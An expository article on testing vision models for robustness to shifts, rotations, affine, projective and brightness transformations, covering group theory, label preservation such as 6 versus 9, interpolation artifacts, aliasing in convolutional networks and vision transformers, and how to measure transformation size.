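# Robustness Tests for Vision Models Built from Groups of Image Transformations

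## Images, groups of transformations and orbits

A vision model is a computer program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as the name of the object in the picture. A robustness test measures whether the answer stays the same after a change to the image that should not affect it. One large class of these tests uses changes drawn from mathematical groups. The tester shifts, rotates, stretches or brightens a picture by a chosen amount, runs the model again and compares the two answers. One labelled image can yield as many test images as the tester wants, so no new photographs are needed.

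People run these tests because they worry about physical variation, the change in an image when the object, camera or light moves. A model that is robust to every generated change may or may not be robust to physical ones. This depends largely on which images a given group can produce from a given picture, so the definitions matter more here than in most benchmarks.

### An image and its transformed copies

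A grey-scale image can be modelled as a function $I$ that gives each point $x$ of the plane a brightness $I(x)$. Soatto (2008) uses this definition in *Steps Toward a Theory of Visual Information*. A colour image is then three such functions. A digital picture stores brightness only on a grid of pixels, so moving it by a fraction of a pixel requires estimating the values in between, which is called interpolation. The definitions below ignore this complication.

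Let $t$ be an invertible map that moves the points of the plane, for example a shift of three units to the right. The transformed image is

$$I_t(x) = I(t^{-1}(x)).$$

The inverse is needed because each point in the new image takes its brightness from the place it came from in the old one. After a shift of three units to the right, for example, position 10 shows what was at position 7. *Geometry of Image Registration* (Bruveris and Holm, 2013), lecture notes on matching brain scans to one another, gives the same rule without the inverse: the point $t(x)$ in the new image has the grey value that $x$ had in the old one.

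### Groups, actions and orbits

A group is a set of transformations that contains the identity, the inverse of each member and the composition of any two. Rotations about the centre of the picture are the standard example. The identity is the rotation by 0 degrees, and the inverse of a rotation by 25 degrees is the rotation by −25 degrees. A rotation by 25 degrees followed by one of 40 degrees is a rotation by 65 degrees, since angles add modulo 360. Formal definitions also require composition to be associative, which is always true for maps of the plane. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues, 2025) uses such a definition for its image classifier.

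The group consists of maps of the plane, while a test needs changed images. A group action supplies the link: it is a rule by which each member of a group turns one image into another, consistently with composition. Bruveris and Holm state two axioms for it. The identity must leave every image as it was, and transforming by $s$ and then by $t$ must give the same image as transforming once by the composition $ts$ ("first $s$, then $t$"). The rule above satisfies both, and the check takes one line:

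$$(I_s)_t(x) = I_s(t^{-1}(x)) = I(s^{-1}(t^{-1}(x))) = I((ts)^{-1}(x)) = I_{ts}(x).$$

If the definition used $I(t(x))$ instead, the transformations would compose in the reverse order. This makes no difference for rotations about one centre, since they commute, but a quarter-turn and a shift put the object in different places depending on which is applied first.

The orbit of an image is the set of images obtained by applying each member of the group to it. Under rotation, the orbit of a picture of a 6 is a closed loop of pictures showing the 6 in every orientation. Because every transformation has an inverse, two orbits that share an image are identical, so each image belongs to exactly one orbit.

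A model $f$ is invariant if its output stays the same when the input is transformed, so that $f(I_t) = f(I)$ for every image $I$ and every $t$ in the group. An invariant classifier therefore gives the same answer for every image in an orbit. A model is equivariant if its output changes in a known, matching way, so that $f(I_t) = t \cdot f(I)$, where the group also acts on outputs. For example, a program that marks the position of the left eye in a portrait should be equivariant to shifts, because the mark has to move with the face. *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* (Romero and Lohit, 2021) gives the example of convolution, the basic operation of many image networks. Shifting the input to a convolution shifts the computed features and leaves them otherwise unchanged. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the group leaves outputs alone. Robustness tests check classifiers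 for invariance and programs that report positions or poses for equivariance.

### The families of transformations

Felix Klein proposed in 1872 that a geometry is a space together with a group of transformations, and that its theorems are the facts the group leaves unchanged. Triggs (1998), in *A Hierarchy of Geometries*, describes the resulting chain of groups for computer vision, from rigid motions through similarities and affine maps to projective maps, each group containing the one before. Testers use the same chain, whose groups differ in how many numbers, or free parameters, it takes to specify one transformation.

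| Family | Free parameters | What a member does | What stays unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 2 | Moves the whole picture | Lengths, angles, directions |
| Similarities | 4 | Shifts, rotates, enlarges or shrinks evenly | Angles, ratios of lengths |
| Affine maps | 6 | Also stretches by unequal amounts in two directions | Parallel lines, ratios of areas |
| Homographies | 8 | Also adds perspective | Straight lines |
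| Diffeomorphisms | Unlimited | Bends the picture smoothly | Connectedness, number of holes |

An affine map is a linear map of the plane followed by a shift. It sends the point $(x, y)$ to $(a_{11}x + a_{12}y + t_x,\; a_{21}x + a_{22}y + t_y)$, so six numbers specify it. Changing one matrix entry can alter rotation, shear and scale at once, so Schmidt and colleagues split every affine map, in exactly one way, into a shift, a possible mirror reflection, a rotation, a shear and a scaling along the two axes. A tester can use this split to set a limit for each component.

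A homography is the map between two pictures of the same plane, for example two photographs of a poster taken from different places. It sends the point $(x, y)$ to $(u/w,\; v/w)$, two ratios with a common denominator, where

$$u = a_1 x + a_2 y + a_3, \qquad v = b_1 x + b_2 y + b_3, \qquad w = c_1 x + c_2 y + c_3.$$

A homography has nine coefficients, but multiplying them all by the same non-zero number gives the same map, so only eight parameters are free. The textbook chapter *Projective Geometry and Transformations of 2D* shows that four pairs of matching points, no three of them on a line, determine the map. An affine map enlarges every part of the picture by the same factor, whereas a homography can enlarge the near tiles of a floor more than the distant ones and make parallel lines converge.

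The denominator $w$ is zero along one line of the plane, and the homography sends the points of that line to infinity. A homography is therefore a smooth deformation of a photograph only if that line lies outside the frame, so the family of homographies is not fully nested within the diffeomorphisms. Shifts, similarities and affine maps are diffeomorphisms without this condition.

The same chapter gives an example of a set of transformations that is not a group. A perspectivity projects one plane onto another along rays through a single point, as a pinhole camera does when it photographs a wall. With Euclidean coordinates on both planes, it has only six free parameters. Composing two perspectivities, as in a photograph of a photograph, gives a homography that is generally not a perspectivity. The group of homographies therefore contains maps that no single direct photograph of the wall could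 produce. Closing a set under composition can add unintended transformations, an issue that comes up again below with rotations.

A diffeomorphism is a smooth, invertible deformation of the image plane whose inverse is also smooth. Bruveris and Holm explain that, in anatomy, the inverse keeps the map from tearing tissue or collapsing it to a point. No finite set of parameters can describe every diffeomorphism. A tester usually specifies one by its displacement field, which gives the distance and direction each image point moves.

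Changes of brightness can also form groups. A contrast change applies the same increasing function $k$ to the brightness of every pixel, giving the new image $k(I(x))$. If $k$ is continuous, strictly increasing and covers the whole range of brightness, it has an inverse of the same kind, and composing two such functions gives a third. For example, the "gamma" setting of photo editors replaces each brightness value $v$ between 0 and 1 by $v^\gamma$. Applying exponent 2 and then exponent 3 is the same as applying exponent 6, and exponent ½ undoes exponent 2. Brightening an image until the sky saturates to plain white is not in the group, because no function can recover the values that saturation has merged. *On the Design and Analysis of Multiple View Descriptors* (2013) identifies everything that survives a contrast change as the geometry of the level curves, the lines joining points of equal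 brightness. A contrast change alters the brightness along these curves but not their position, and the curves alone are enough to rebuild the image up to a contrast change.

Geometric and brightness changes give the same result in either order. For example, rotating a picture and then darkening it produces the same image as darkening it and then rotating it. A tester can therefore combine the two kinds of change into one larger group.

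Soatto divides the nuisances in image formation into those that have the structure of a group, and so can be inverted, and those that don't, such as occlusion (one surface hiding another from the camera), cast shadows and sensor noise. If a mug hides a book's title in a photograph, no operation on that photograph alone can recover the title.

### How this differs from changing each pixel a little

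An older kind of robustness test adds a small arbitrary number to every pixel, within a fixed limit, and searches for the combination that makes the model fail. In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) contrast this approach with their own, which looks for the smallest geometric transformation that causes an error rather than the smallest pixel change.

The two approaches explore very different sets of images. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the usual size for handwritten digits, allows 784 independent pixel changes, while a shift has two parameters at any resolution. A small shift is often a large pixel change, since a pixel at the edge of a black stroke on white paper flips completely when the stroke moves. Simard, LeCun and Denker (1992) illustrate this in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*. When a picture of a 3 slides upward, the middle pixel of the top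 row goes from black to white three times as the three strokes pass. A model that tolerates small pixel changes is therefore not guaranteed to tolerate a shift of a few pixels. Expressing the size of both kinds of change on one scale is a separate problem.

If we ignore the limits of the brightness range, pixel noise has a group structure, as rotations do. Adding one image to another is a group action, with subtraction as the inverse, and the orbit of any image is the set of all images. Complete invariance to this group would force a model to give the same answer to every image, so no one requires it. The next argument shows that groups of geometric transformations have a milder form of the same problem.

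### Why a test range is not a group, and what follows for 6 and 9

A sensible test of a digit reader uses only some rotations, for example those up to 30 degrees either way. The test range is the part of a group that a test covers. The range in this example is a neighbourhood of the identity, meaning that it contains the identity and everything close to it. It also contains the inverse of each of its rotations. But it is not a group, because two 30-degree rotations in the same direction make a 60-degree rotation, which lies outside the range.

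This has a surprising consequence for anyone who wants a model to be exactly invariant within the range.

1. For every possible image $I$, and every angle $a$ of at most 30 degrees, the classifier gives $I_a$ the same label as $I$.
2. Rotating an image six times by 30 degrees gives the same result as rotating it once by 180 degrees.
3. Each of the five intermediate results is itself an image, so the promise about every possible image covers it as well.
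4. In some typefaces, a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9.

From the opening three statements, the labels of $I$, $I_{30}$, $I_{60}$, and so on up to $I_{180}$ are all equal. Given the fact about typefaces, the classifier must therefore give 6 and 9 the same label. Shrinking the range lengthens the chain, to 180 links for a range of one degree, but does not change the conclusion. Van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood*, state the general principle that a function strictly invariant to some transformations is also invariant to all their compositions, because the invariance holds again at each transformed point. Christie and Aston (2024), in *Symmetry*, make the same observation for statistical regression and extend it to inverses.

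The argument also applies to transformations other than rotation. Small affine maps compose to every affine map that does not mirror the picture, so a classifier exactly invariant to slight affine changes on all images would give the same label to any two shapes that differ by a stretch, however large. It could still distinguish mirror images, because no sequence of small affine maps produces a reflection. Exact invariance to small smooth deformations would merge even more shapes. If the digits 0, 6 and 9 are drawn in black on white with smooth outlines, each is a blob with one hole, and a sequence of small deformations can turn any of them into any other. The 8 has two holes, so it stays separate. Soatto makes a related remark that shape "becomes indiscriminative" under invariance to general viewpoints. Invariance to contrast changes does little harm by comparison, since a digit remains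 the same digit when its brightness range shrinks. It would only hurt tasks whose answer depends on absolute brightness, such as telling dusk from noon.

A good digit classifier separates 6 from 9, so it cannot be robust to small rotations on every possible image. If a 6 is rotated slowly through 180 degrees, the classifier's answer must change at some angle, and just before that angle a tiny further rotation changes the label. Training cannot remove this change, but it can move it to an angle where real digits seldom lie. The robustness claim must therefore be limited to images drawn from data.

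Suppose digits in the data lean by at most $s$ degrees and the test rotates them by up to $r$ degrees more. A 6 can then lean by up to $s + r$ degrees one way, and a 9 by up to $s + r$ degrees the other way. A 6 rotated 90 degrees one way is the same picture as a 9 rotated 90 degrees the other way, so $s + r$ must stay below 90 to keep the test from containing identical pictures with different correct answers. For example, if the test rotates digits by up to 30 degrees, the digits in the data must lean by less than 60.

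The same difficulty arises in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (2023), which uses a digit task that allows only rotations between −60 and 60 degrees so that one digit is not mistaken for another. If a digit already leans by 20 degrees, rotating it a further 50 puts it at 70, outside the limit. The safe range depends on the individual image, so a fixed range is a compromise.

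One can also relax the requirement of exact invariance instead of restricting the images. Van der Wilk and colleagues do this with a property they call insensitivity, which means that a random transformation has only a small probability of changing the model's numerical score by more than a set tolerance. Small changes in score can add up along the chain, so a model may be insensitive to slight rotations and still separate 6 from 9. *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations* (2017) similarly distinguishes invariance to a whole group from stability under small deformations, and notes that one may want both in the same network, such as invariance to rotating the whole picture and stability to local shifts.

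The limit also affects how networks are built. Romero and Lohit build networks whose layers are equivariant to only part of a group, such as rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction. They point out that upright elephants are much more common in photographs than upside-down ones. They show that such partial equivariance is in general only approximate, and exact only when the chosen part is itself a group. For example, a layer that covers rotations only up to 90 degrees cannot represent a feature at 80 degrees after the input turns by another 30.

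A defensible claim of robustness should specify a source of images, a test range of transformations, and the share of images from that source that the model labels correctly under every transformation in the range. This share, for example 85 per cent, is the worst-case accuracy. It does not justify conclusions about images from other sources or about transformations just outside the range, even though those transformations are compositions of ones inside it.

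### The assumption that labels survive

Every test of this kind assumes that the original label is still correct for the transformed image. This assumption is easy to overlook because it so often holds. Schmidt and colleagues classify insects, and an insect rotated by 90 degrees is still the same insect. The assumption can fail for digits. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) distinguish three cases when a digit is rotated by a half-turn. A 0 remains a 0, so invariance is correct. A 6 becomes a 9, so invariance is incorrect. A 4 becomes a shape that the data do not contain, a case they call extrinsic.

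They also calculate the minimum error caused by imposing the wrong invariance. A classifier that is invariant by construction must give every image in an orbit the same label. Its best choice is the label with the most data in that orbit, and it will misclassify the images there that have other labels. For example, if an orbit contains two images with different labels, one making up 40 per cent of the data and the other 30 per cent, no invariant classifier can have an error rate below 30 per cent.

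To check this on digits, Wang and colleagues built a network invariant to quarter-turns and mirror reflections and compared it with a plain convolutional network. In theory, an invariant network misreads half of all sixes and nines, which make up a fifth of digits, so it should make at least 10 per cent errors on printed digits. The invariant network scored 92.5 per cent overall, against 96.6 for the plain one. It scored 63 per cent against 95 on sixes, and 76 against 96 on nines. Both scores are above the theoretical ceiling of 50 per cent for these digits, and the researchers suggest this is probably because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. On handwritten digits, the gap for sixes shrank to about four points. The larger loss was on the 2, at 92 per cent against 99, because a vertical flip makes a handwritten 2 look like a 5.

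The extrinsic case can also hurt performance, even though no labels contradict each other. In a simulated task by the same team, a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, on a table whose halves were different shades of grey. The data contained no mirrored scenes. A control network built to respect mirror symmetry succeeded 71.5 per cent of the time, against 99.5 per cent for an ordinary one, because the symmetric network could tell left from right only by learning the shades. The upside-down 4 poses a related problem for testers, because a model's error on a picture that no user would ever submit may be a poor guide to its usefulness, even if everyone agrees what the picture shows.

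Whether a transformation preserves labels depends on the data as much as on the transformation. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) notes that sixes and nines in photographs of house numbers, unlike handwritten ones, are usually indistinguishable once rotation is allowed. Its experiments include a version without those two digits, which helps separate errors caused by the test from errors caused by the model. Even in that version, full rotation raised a standard network's error from 2.09 to 5.39 per cent, an increase that ambiguous labels cannot explain.

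Another remedy is to let the range vary by class. *RECON* (2025) groups similar images and estimates the normal orientations of each group, so that sixes and nines keep distinct natural poses. A tester could use these estimates to set a separate range for each kind of object, though most tests use one range for all.

### Where the idea comes from

Explaining differences between shapes by transformations is older than computer vision. In *Growth and Form*, the biologist D'Arcy Thompson compared related animal forms by deforming a coordinate grid to carry one form into another. Ulf Grenander later generalised the approach into pattern theory. As Bruveris and Holm summarise it, the patterns we observe are pure patterns distorted by a limited family of deformations. This idea, called a deformable template, is most developed in medicine, where researchers treat a scan of one brain as a smooth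 deformation of a standard brain and study the deformation. *Overview of the Geometries of Shape Spaces and Diffeomorphism Groups* (2013) explains changes in shape by the action of a deformation group.

Early digit readers compared a new image with stored ones pixel by pixel, and by that measure a slightly rotated 3 can be far from the original. Matching deformable templates helped but took a lot of computation. In 1992, Simard, LeCun and Denker proposed a method that needed less. Rotating a 3 by small amounts traces a curve through the space of all images. That curve generally has no formula, but its tangent, the straight line that touches it at the original image, is easy to compute. Simard and colleagues compared images using these tangents and tested the resulting "tangent distance" on large databases of handwritten characters from the Post Office and from NIST, the American standards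 institute.

This work used transformations to make better classifiers, and testing came later. According to Fawzi and Frossard, existing measurements of invariance covered only one-dimensional changes such as rotation, only neural networks, or only artificial images such as wave patterns. Other comparisons each required a new data set of transformed images, which was laborious to build. Using a group with a few parameters, they wrote one procedure that works for any classifier and any low-dimensional family of transformations, including combinations of shifts, rotations and enlargements. They found that two classifiers of similar accuracy can differ in how much transformation they tolerate.

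## What pixels do to a transformation

The group laws hold exactly for images defined at every point of the plane, but they fail on digital images, where interpolation has to supply the values between pixels. Interpolation also leaves artifacts in the image, and a model may react to them rather than to the transformation.

### Half a pixel, twice

Suppose an image is a single row of five pixels, [0, 0, 1, 0, 0], and we shift it half a pixel to the right. Each new pixel falls midway between two old ones, so linear interpolation gives it their average, and the row becomes [0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0]. A second half-pixel shift gives [0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25], while a single whole-pixel shift of the original gives [0, 0, 0, 1, 0]. Under the group law for composition, these last two rows should be equal.

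The law for inverses fails too. Shifting the row half a pixel to the right and then half a pixel to the left gives [0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0] instead of the original. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) describes the same failure for rotations, where turning a picture by some angle and then back does not restore it. The paper's interpolation error is the difference between the picture transformed in two steps and the picture transformed once by the combined amount. For two half-pixel shifts of the original row to the right, the error is [0, 0, 0.25, −0.5, 0.25]. Bounds on the size of this error are central to proofs of robustness to rotation.

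Whole-pixel shifts need no interpolation, and they compose correctly until part of the image moves past the border. Shifting the row three steps to the right pushes the bright pixel out, and shifting it three steps back leaves only zeros. A cyclic shift avoids this by letting the pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. The five cyclic shifts of a five-pixel row form an exact group.

### Ways of estimating the missing values

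Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, so it creates no new brightness values, but it rounds every displacement to whole pixels. Two successive shifts of 0.4 pixels leave the picture unchanged, while a single shift of 0.8 moves it by a full pixel. In a rotated picture the rounding varies from place to place, so straight edges become jagged.

Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels and gives the nearer ones more weight. For a point that lies a fraction $a$ of the way from the left column to the right one, and $b$ of the way from the upper row to the lower, the value is

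$$v = (1-a)(1-b)\,p_{00} + a(1-b)\,p_{10} + (1-a)b\,p_{01} + ab\,p_{11},$$

where the first index of $p$ gives the column and the second the row. Bicubic interpolation uses a block of four by four pixels and fits cubic curves through them. Some of its weights are negative, which keeps edges sharper. With one common set of weights, a half-pixel shift turns the example row into [0, −0.06, 0.56, 0.56, −0.06], and a second leaves a peak of about 0.64, against 0.5 for the linear method. The software must then raise the negative values to zero, since no pixel can be darker than black.

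Sinc interpolation does obey the composition law for shifts. It treats the row as endlessly repeating and rebuilds the smoothest wave that passes through its pixels. The half-pixel shift then gives roughly [0.2, −0.25, 0.65, 0.65, −0.25], and a second one gives exactly [0, 0, 0, 1, 0]. However, the method adds ripples around every sharp edge. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) use this method for some of their tests and acknowledge that both it and cyclic shifting produce artefacts that natural images do not have.

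The choice of interpolation method matters most for very small movements. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, measured how strongly networks react to small smooth deformations relative to random noise of the same size. The result depended on the interpolation method when displacements were well below one pixel. This dependence vanished at about one pixel, so they took their main measurements there.

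### Blur, lost content and invented content

Averaging neighbouring pixels weakens fine detail. Under linear interpolation, a half-pixel shift turns alternating black and white columns into uniform grey, whereas a whole-pixel shift leaves them intact. A model that handles a shift of 3 pixels but fails at 2.5 may therefore be failing because of the blur, not the shift. Resizing also blurs images. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) shows a picture of a frog that is visibly less clear after being rescaled and returned to its original size.

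The border causes two further problems. When a square picture is rotated by 30 degrees inside its own frame, about 15 per cent of it leaves the frame at the corners, and the software must fill an equal area of the new picture that has no source. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) filled this area with black in its standard setting and also tried mirrored content. A camera tilted by 30 degrees would record more of the scene in those corners instead of black triangles. Mirroring avoids the hard edge but can duplicate part of an object, and cyclic filling puts a strip from the left side of the scene next to the right side.

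In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) tile copies of the picture into a mosaic, transform the mosaic and cut out the centre. This removes the black borders, but a shift then becomes a cyclic shift, which leaves a seam wherever opposite edges of the photograph do not match. One set of images instead has a soft circular window, which hides the border altogether.

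Moving a crop window within a larger photograph imitates a camera more closely. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, resize each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and move a 224 by 224 window within it. With each one-pixel horizontal shift, a column of real scene disappears on one side and another appears on the other, much as when a camera turns very slightly. A centred window can move at most 16 pixels in any direction before it reaches the edge of the picture.

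Rotating a square picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees avoids all three side effects, because every pixel moves exactly onto another pixel's position. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, relied on this when they trained a network to recognise how far a picture had been turned. They turned the pictures by transposing and flipping the pixel array, which leaves no easily detectable traces. They rejected changes of scale because resizing does leave traces, which the network could have learned to spot instead of the objects.

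### Aliasing inside the network

Even an exact whole-pixel shift can change a model's answer, because most networks discard some positions to save computation. A convolution is equivariant to shifts, and averaging its output over all positions gives an invariant result. But networks usually subsample at several stages, keeping only every second value. This can cause aliasing, where a pattern too fine for the remaining samples turns into a different, coarser one, as when a wheel on film seems to spin backwards. According to the sampling theorem, avoiding aliasing requires at least two samples per cycle of the fastest oscillation in the signal.

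Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example of how shifting the input can change the output of max-pooling. Max-pooling replaces each non-overlapping pair of neighbours with the larger of the two. It turns [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1] into [0, 1, 0, 1], but if the input shifts by one place, the output becomes [1, 1, 1, 1]. Max-pooling first takes the maximum at every position, giving [0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1], which shifts along with the input. It then keeps every other value, and which values it keeps depends on the pattern's position.

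After several such stages the effect is large. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, note that one network of the time, InceptionResNetV2, subsamples by a factor of 60 in each direction. Exact invariance should then hold for only one shift in 3,600. They showed 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories, to six ready-trained networks. Each photograph came in two versions one pixel apart, made in four ways:

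- cutting a square from the photograph, resizing it, and repeating this with the square moved by a pixel;
- shrinking the photograph to about 100 pixels, placing it on a black canvas of 224 by 224, and moving it by a pixel;
- doing the same with the black area filled by a smooth continuation of the picture;
- keeping the place on the canvas and enlarging the picture from 100 to 101 pixels.

With moved squares, the top answer changed for 5 to 14 per cent of photographs across the tabulated networks. On the black canvas, it changed for 11 to 29 per cent. The two canvas pictures contain the same pixel values in slightly different places, so interpolation cannot explain why the networks' answers differ.

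The two methods also give different results because a black border can inflate the measured sensitivity by looking unfamiliar. When the embedded picture was close to the size used in training, the answer changed about 10 per cent of the time, against roughly 30 per cent at 100 pixels for the more modern networks. Even in the test that moved squares without a canvas, the rate was near zero for photographs that closely resembled training images and approached 30 per cent for unusual ones. Azulay and Weiss concluded that training on randomly cropped pictures had made the networks invariant mainly for familiar kinds of image.

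Zhang's proposed fix, taken from signal processing, is to blur the values before discarding any. With weights of 1, 2 and 1, the two outputs in the example become [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] and [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75], which are closer together than before. In ResNet50, a widely used network, a slightly wider blur raised the share of ImageNet pictures that received the same label at two random positions from 89.2 to 91.3 per cent. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2 to 77.0 per cent, even though blurring removes information.

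When Azulay and Weiss then tested the repaired networks on the black canvas, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15 per cent of answers if the picture's size was unfamiliar. They attribute this to the non-linear steps after each blur, which bring fine detail back. In their example, sampling a blurred signal and its shifted copy gives (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0), which have the same sum. If the next step passes only values above 5, the sums become 0 and 6.

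Another repair adapts the sampling grid to the content of the image, so the grid moves with the image. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) uses this method to achieve perfect invariance to cyclic shifts without blurring. The guarantee does not hold when a camera moves, because new content enters at the edge. Shifman and Weiss tested a different network, whose output is provably constant under cyclic shifts, on windows moved by one pixel. For about a tenth of pictures, at least one of these moves changed which stored photograph the network rated most similar.

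### Vision transformers and current encoders

Most newer systems use vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Michaeli and Soudry point out that this step is equivalent to a convolution that keeps one position in 16, so the coarsest subsampling happens at the start. A one-pixel shift also changes the contents of every patch.

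On ImageNet, the hybrid transformer XCiT-Small kept the same label for 91.4 per cent of pictures after a random whole-pixel cyclic shift and for 89.8 per cent after a half-pixel one. A redesigned version, which filters out fine detail before each subsampling, kept the same label for more than 99 per cent under both kinds of shift and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy, but took 487 hours to train instead of 69. An adaptive grid gave 100 per cent on whole-pixel shifts but 94.0 per cent on half-pixel ones, so a test limited to whole-pixel shifts would have missed its failures.

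The choice of test can reverse a ranking of models. When Michaeli and Soudry moved a window over the photograph by up to six pixels, a plain vision transformer lost more accuracy than any other model. When they moved the photograph by up to one pixel with bilinear interpolation, the same model beat the unmodified hybrid designs. The tests differ in range as well as method, so the reversal cannot be attributed to interpolation alone.

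The earlier *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) moved the window by up to 16 pixels and found that a vision transformer kept its accuracy about as well as convolutional networks did. This result and the findings above can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because accuracy stays level when as many answers turn right as turn wrong. Detecting those changes requires comparing the answers picture by picture.

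Shifman and Weiss made that comparison for two large encoders, networks whose output serves as the input to other programs. Under a random one-pixel move of the window, the label stayed the same 97.6 per cent of the time for DINOv2, trained by Meta on unlabelled photographs, and 94.4 per cent for OpenCLIP, trained on photographs with captions. The worst one-pixel move for each picture changed the label for about 7 per cent of pictures with DINOv2 and 15 per cent with OpenCLIP. They also checked which of 1,300 other photographs of the same category the encoder placed closest to each picture, and the worst move changed the result for about 40 per cent. Photographs of the same category may be nearly tied for closeness, so a change of nearest neighbour can reflect a much smaller disturbance than a change of label.

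The patch grid also affects tasks that need an answer at every pixel. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, ran DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 with the grid in four positions, half a patch apart, and averaged the results. On street scenes, a standard score for labelling regions (0 to 100) rose from 52.9 to 53.5. Averaging over four ordinary whole-pixel shifts gave 53.2, so about half of the gain came from averaging itself. When matching points between two pictures, accuracy rose from 24.4 to 28.2 per cent with DINOv2, but by only about one percentage point with DINOv3.

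Systems that answer questions about pictures have the same problem. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) applied eight cyclic horizontal shifts of up to 16 pixels to each picture. At least one shift changed the answer for 11 to 24 per cent of pictures in five open models, 19 per cent in GPT-4o and 17 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now several generations old. Any single shift changed only 4 to 8 per cent of answers. Some of these systems first shrink the picture, which turns a whole-pixel shift into a fractional one. If a picture 1,024 pixels wide shrinks to 336, a four-pixel shift becomes a shift of about 1.3 pixels.

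### Controls for a sound test

A test should compare two pictures that interpolation has blurred equally. For example, shifting the example row half a pixel to the left and to the right gives [0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0] and [0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0], which are exact copies one pixel apart. Pictures rotated by +10 and −10 degrees are similarly matched in blur. Running the original through the rotation routine at zero degrees does not blur it, because bilinear interpolation at the exact grid points returns the original pixel values. If a test combines a rotation with a shift, the tester should compose the two maps first and interpolate once, because each extra interpolation adds blur.

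A square picture fits on a canvas about 1.42 times as wide at every angle of rotation, so a picture 158 pixels wide fits on a canvas 224 pixels wide. Rosenfeld and colleagues also enlarged the canvas when they rotated pictures by 30 degrees, so that no content was cut off. The unrotated picture should sit on the same canvas, because the black surround can lower accuracy by itself. Applying a circular window to both versions also works, but it removes the corners.

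Quarter turns help to show whether a failure comes from the processing or from the orientation. *What DINO saw* (2026) gives DINOv2 photographs rotated by a quarter turn, turns the features back, and tests how well they support the labelling of regions. The score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.762 for untouched pictures, 0.760 after a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a quarter turn. Neither operation interpolates or leaves empty corners, so the drop after the quarter turn must come from the sideways content and from how the network handles position.

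The check is harder to interpret for some convolutional networks, because aliasing can change the answer even when the rotation is exact. Suppose a network keeps pixels 0, 2, 4, ..., 222 of a 224-pixel row. After a half-turn, those positions hold the pixels that were at 223, 221, 219, ..., 1, so the sampling grid has in effect moved by one pixel. Vision transformers avoid this problem if their patches divide the image evenly, because a quarter turn moves each patch exactly onto a position in the patch grid.

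## Measuring how large a transformation is

To find the smallest transformation that fools a classifier, Fawzi and Frossard measured size by geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest route between the original and transformed images that passes only through transformed versions of the original. Other possible measures are the transformation's parameter values, in units such as degrees or pixels, and the pixel distance between the two images.

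### Degrees and pixels

When a family has one parameter, the parameter's value measures size well. A rotation by 20 degrees is larger than one by 10. A rotation combined with a shift has no obvious size, because degrees and pixels are different units. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, plotted the stability of their classifiers against the sum of the angle in degrees and the horizontal and vertical shifts in pixels. By this measure, a rotation by 20 degrees is as large as a rotation by 14 degrees with a shift of 3 pixels across and 3 down. If the angles were in radians, the first would have size 0.35 and the second 6.24.

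One could convert angles to pixels by measuring how far points move. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ moves a point at distance $r$ from the centre by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$. Ten degrees moves the middle of the picture's edge by about 2.8 pixels if the picture is 32 pixels wide and by 19.5 if it is 224 wide, while the centre does not move. The conversion therefore depends on the size of the picture and on where the object lies in it.

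### Pixel distance

The norm $\|I\|$ of an image $I$ is the square root of the sum of its squared brightness values. The pixel distance between images $I$ and $J$ is $\|I - J\|$. The distance between an image and its transformed version gives the size of any transformation in the same unit. People who test models with pixel noise use either this distance or the largest change to any single brightness value.

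Even slight transformations are very large by these measures. Rowe and colleagues list the usual noise limits on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. No value may change by more than 0.3 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or by more than 0.031 in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two 32-by-32 photographs that were misclassified after a small rotation and shift. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87. The pixel distance was at least 15.83, compared with 1.7 if every value changed by 0.031.

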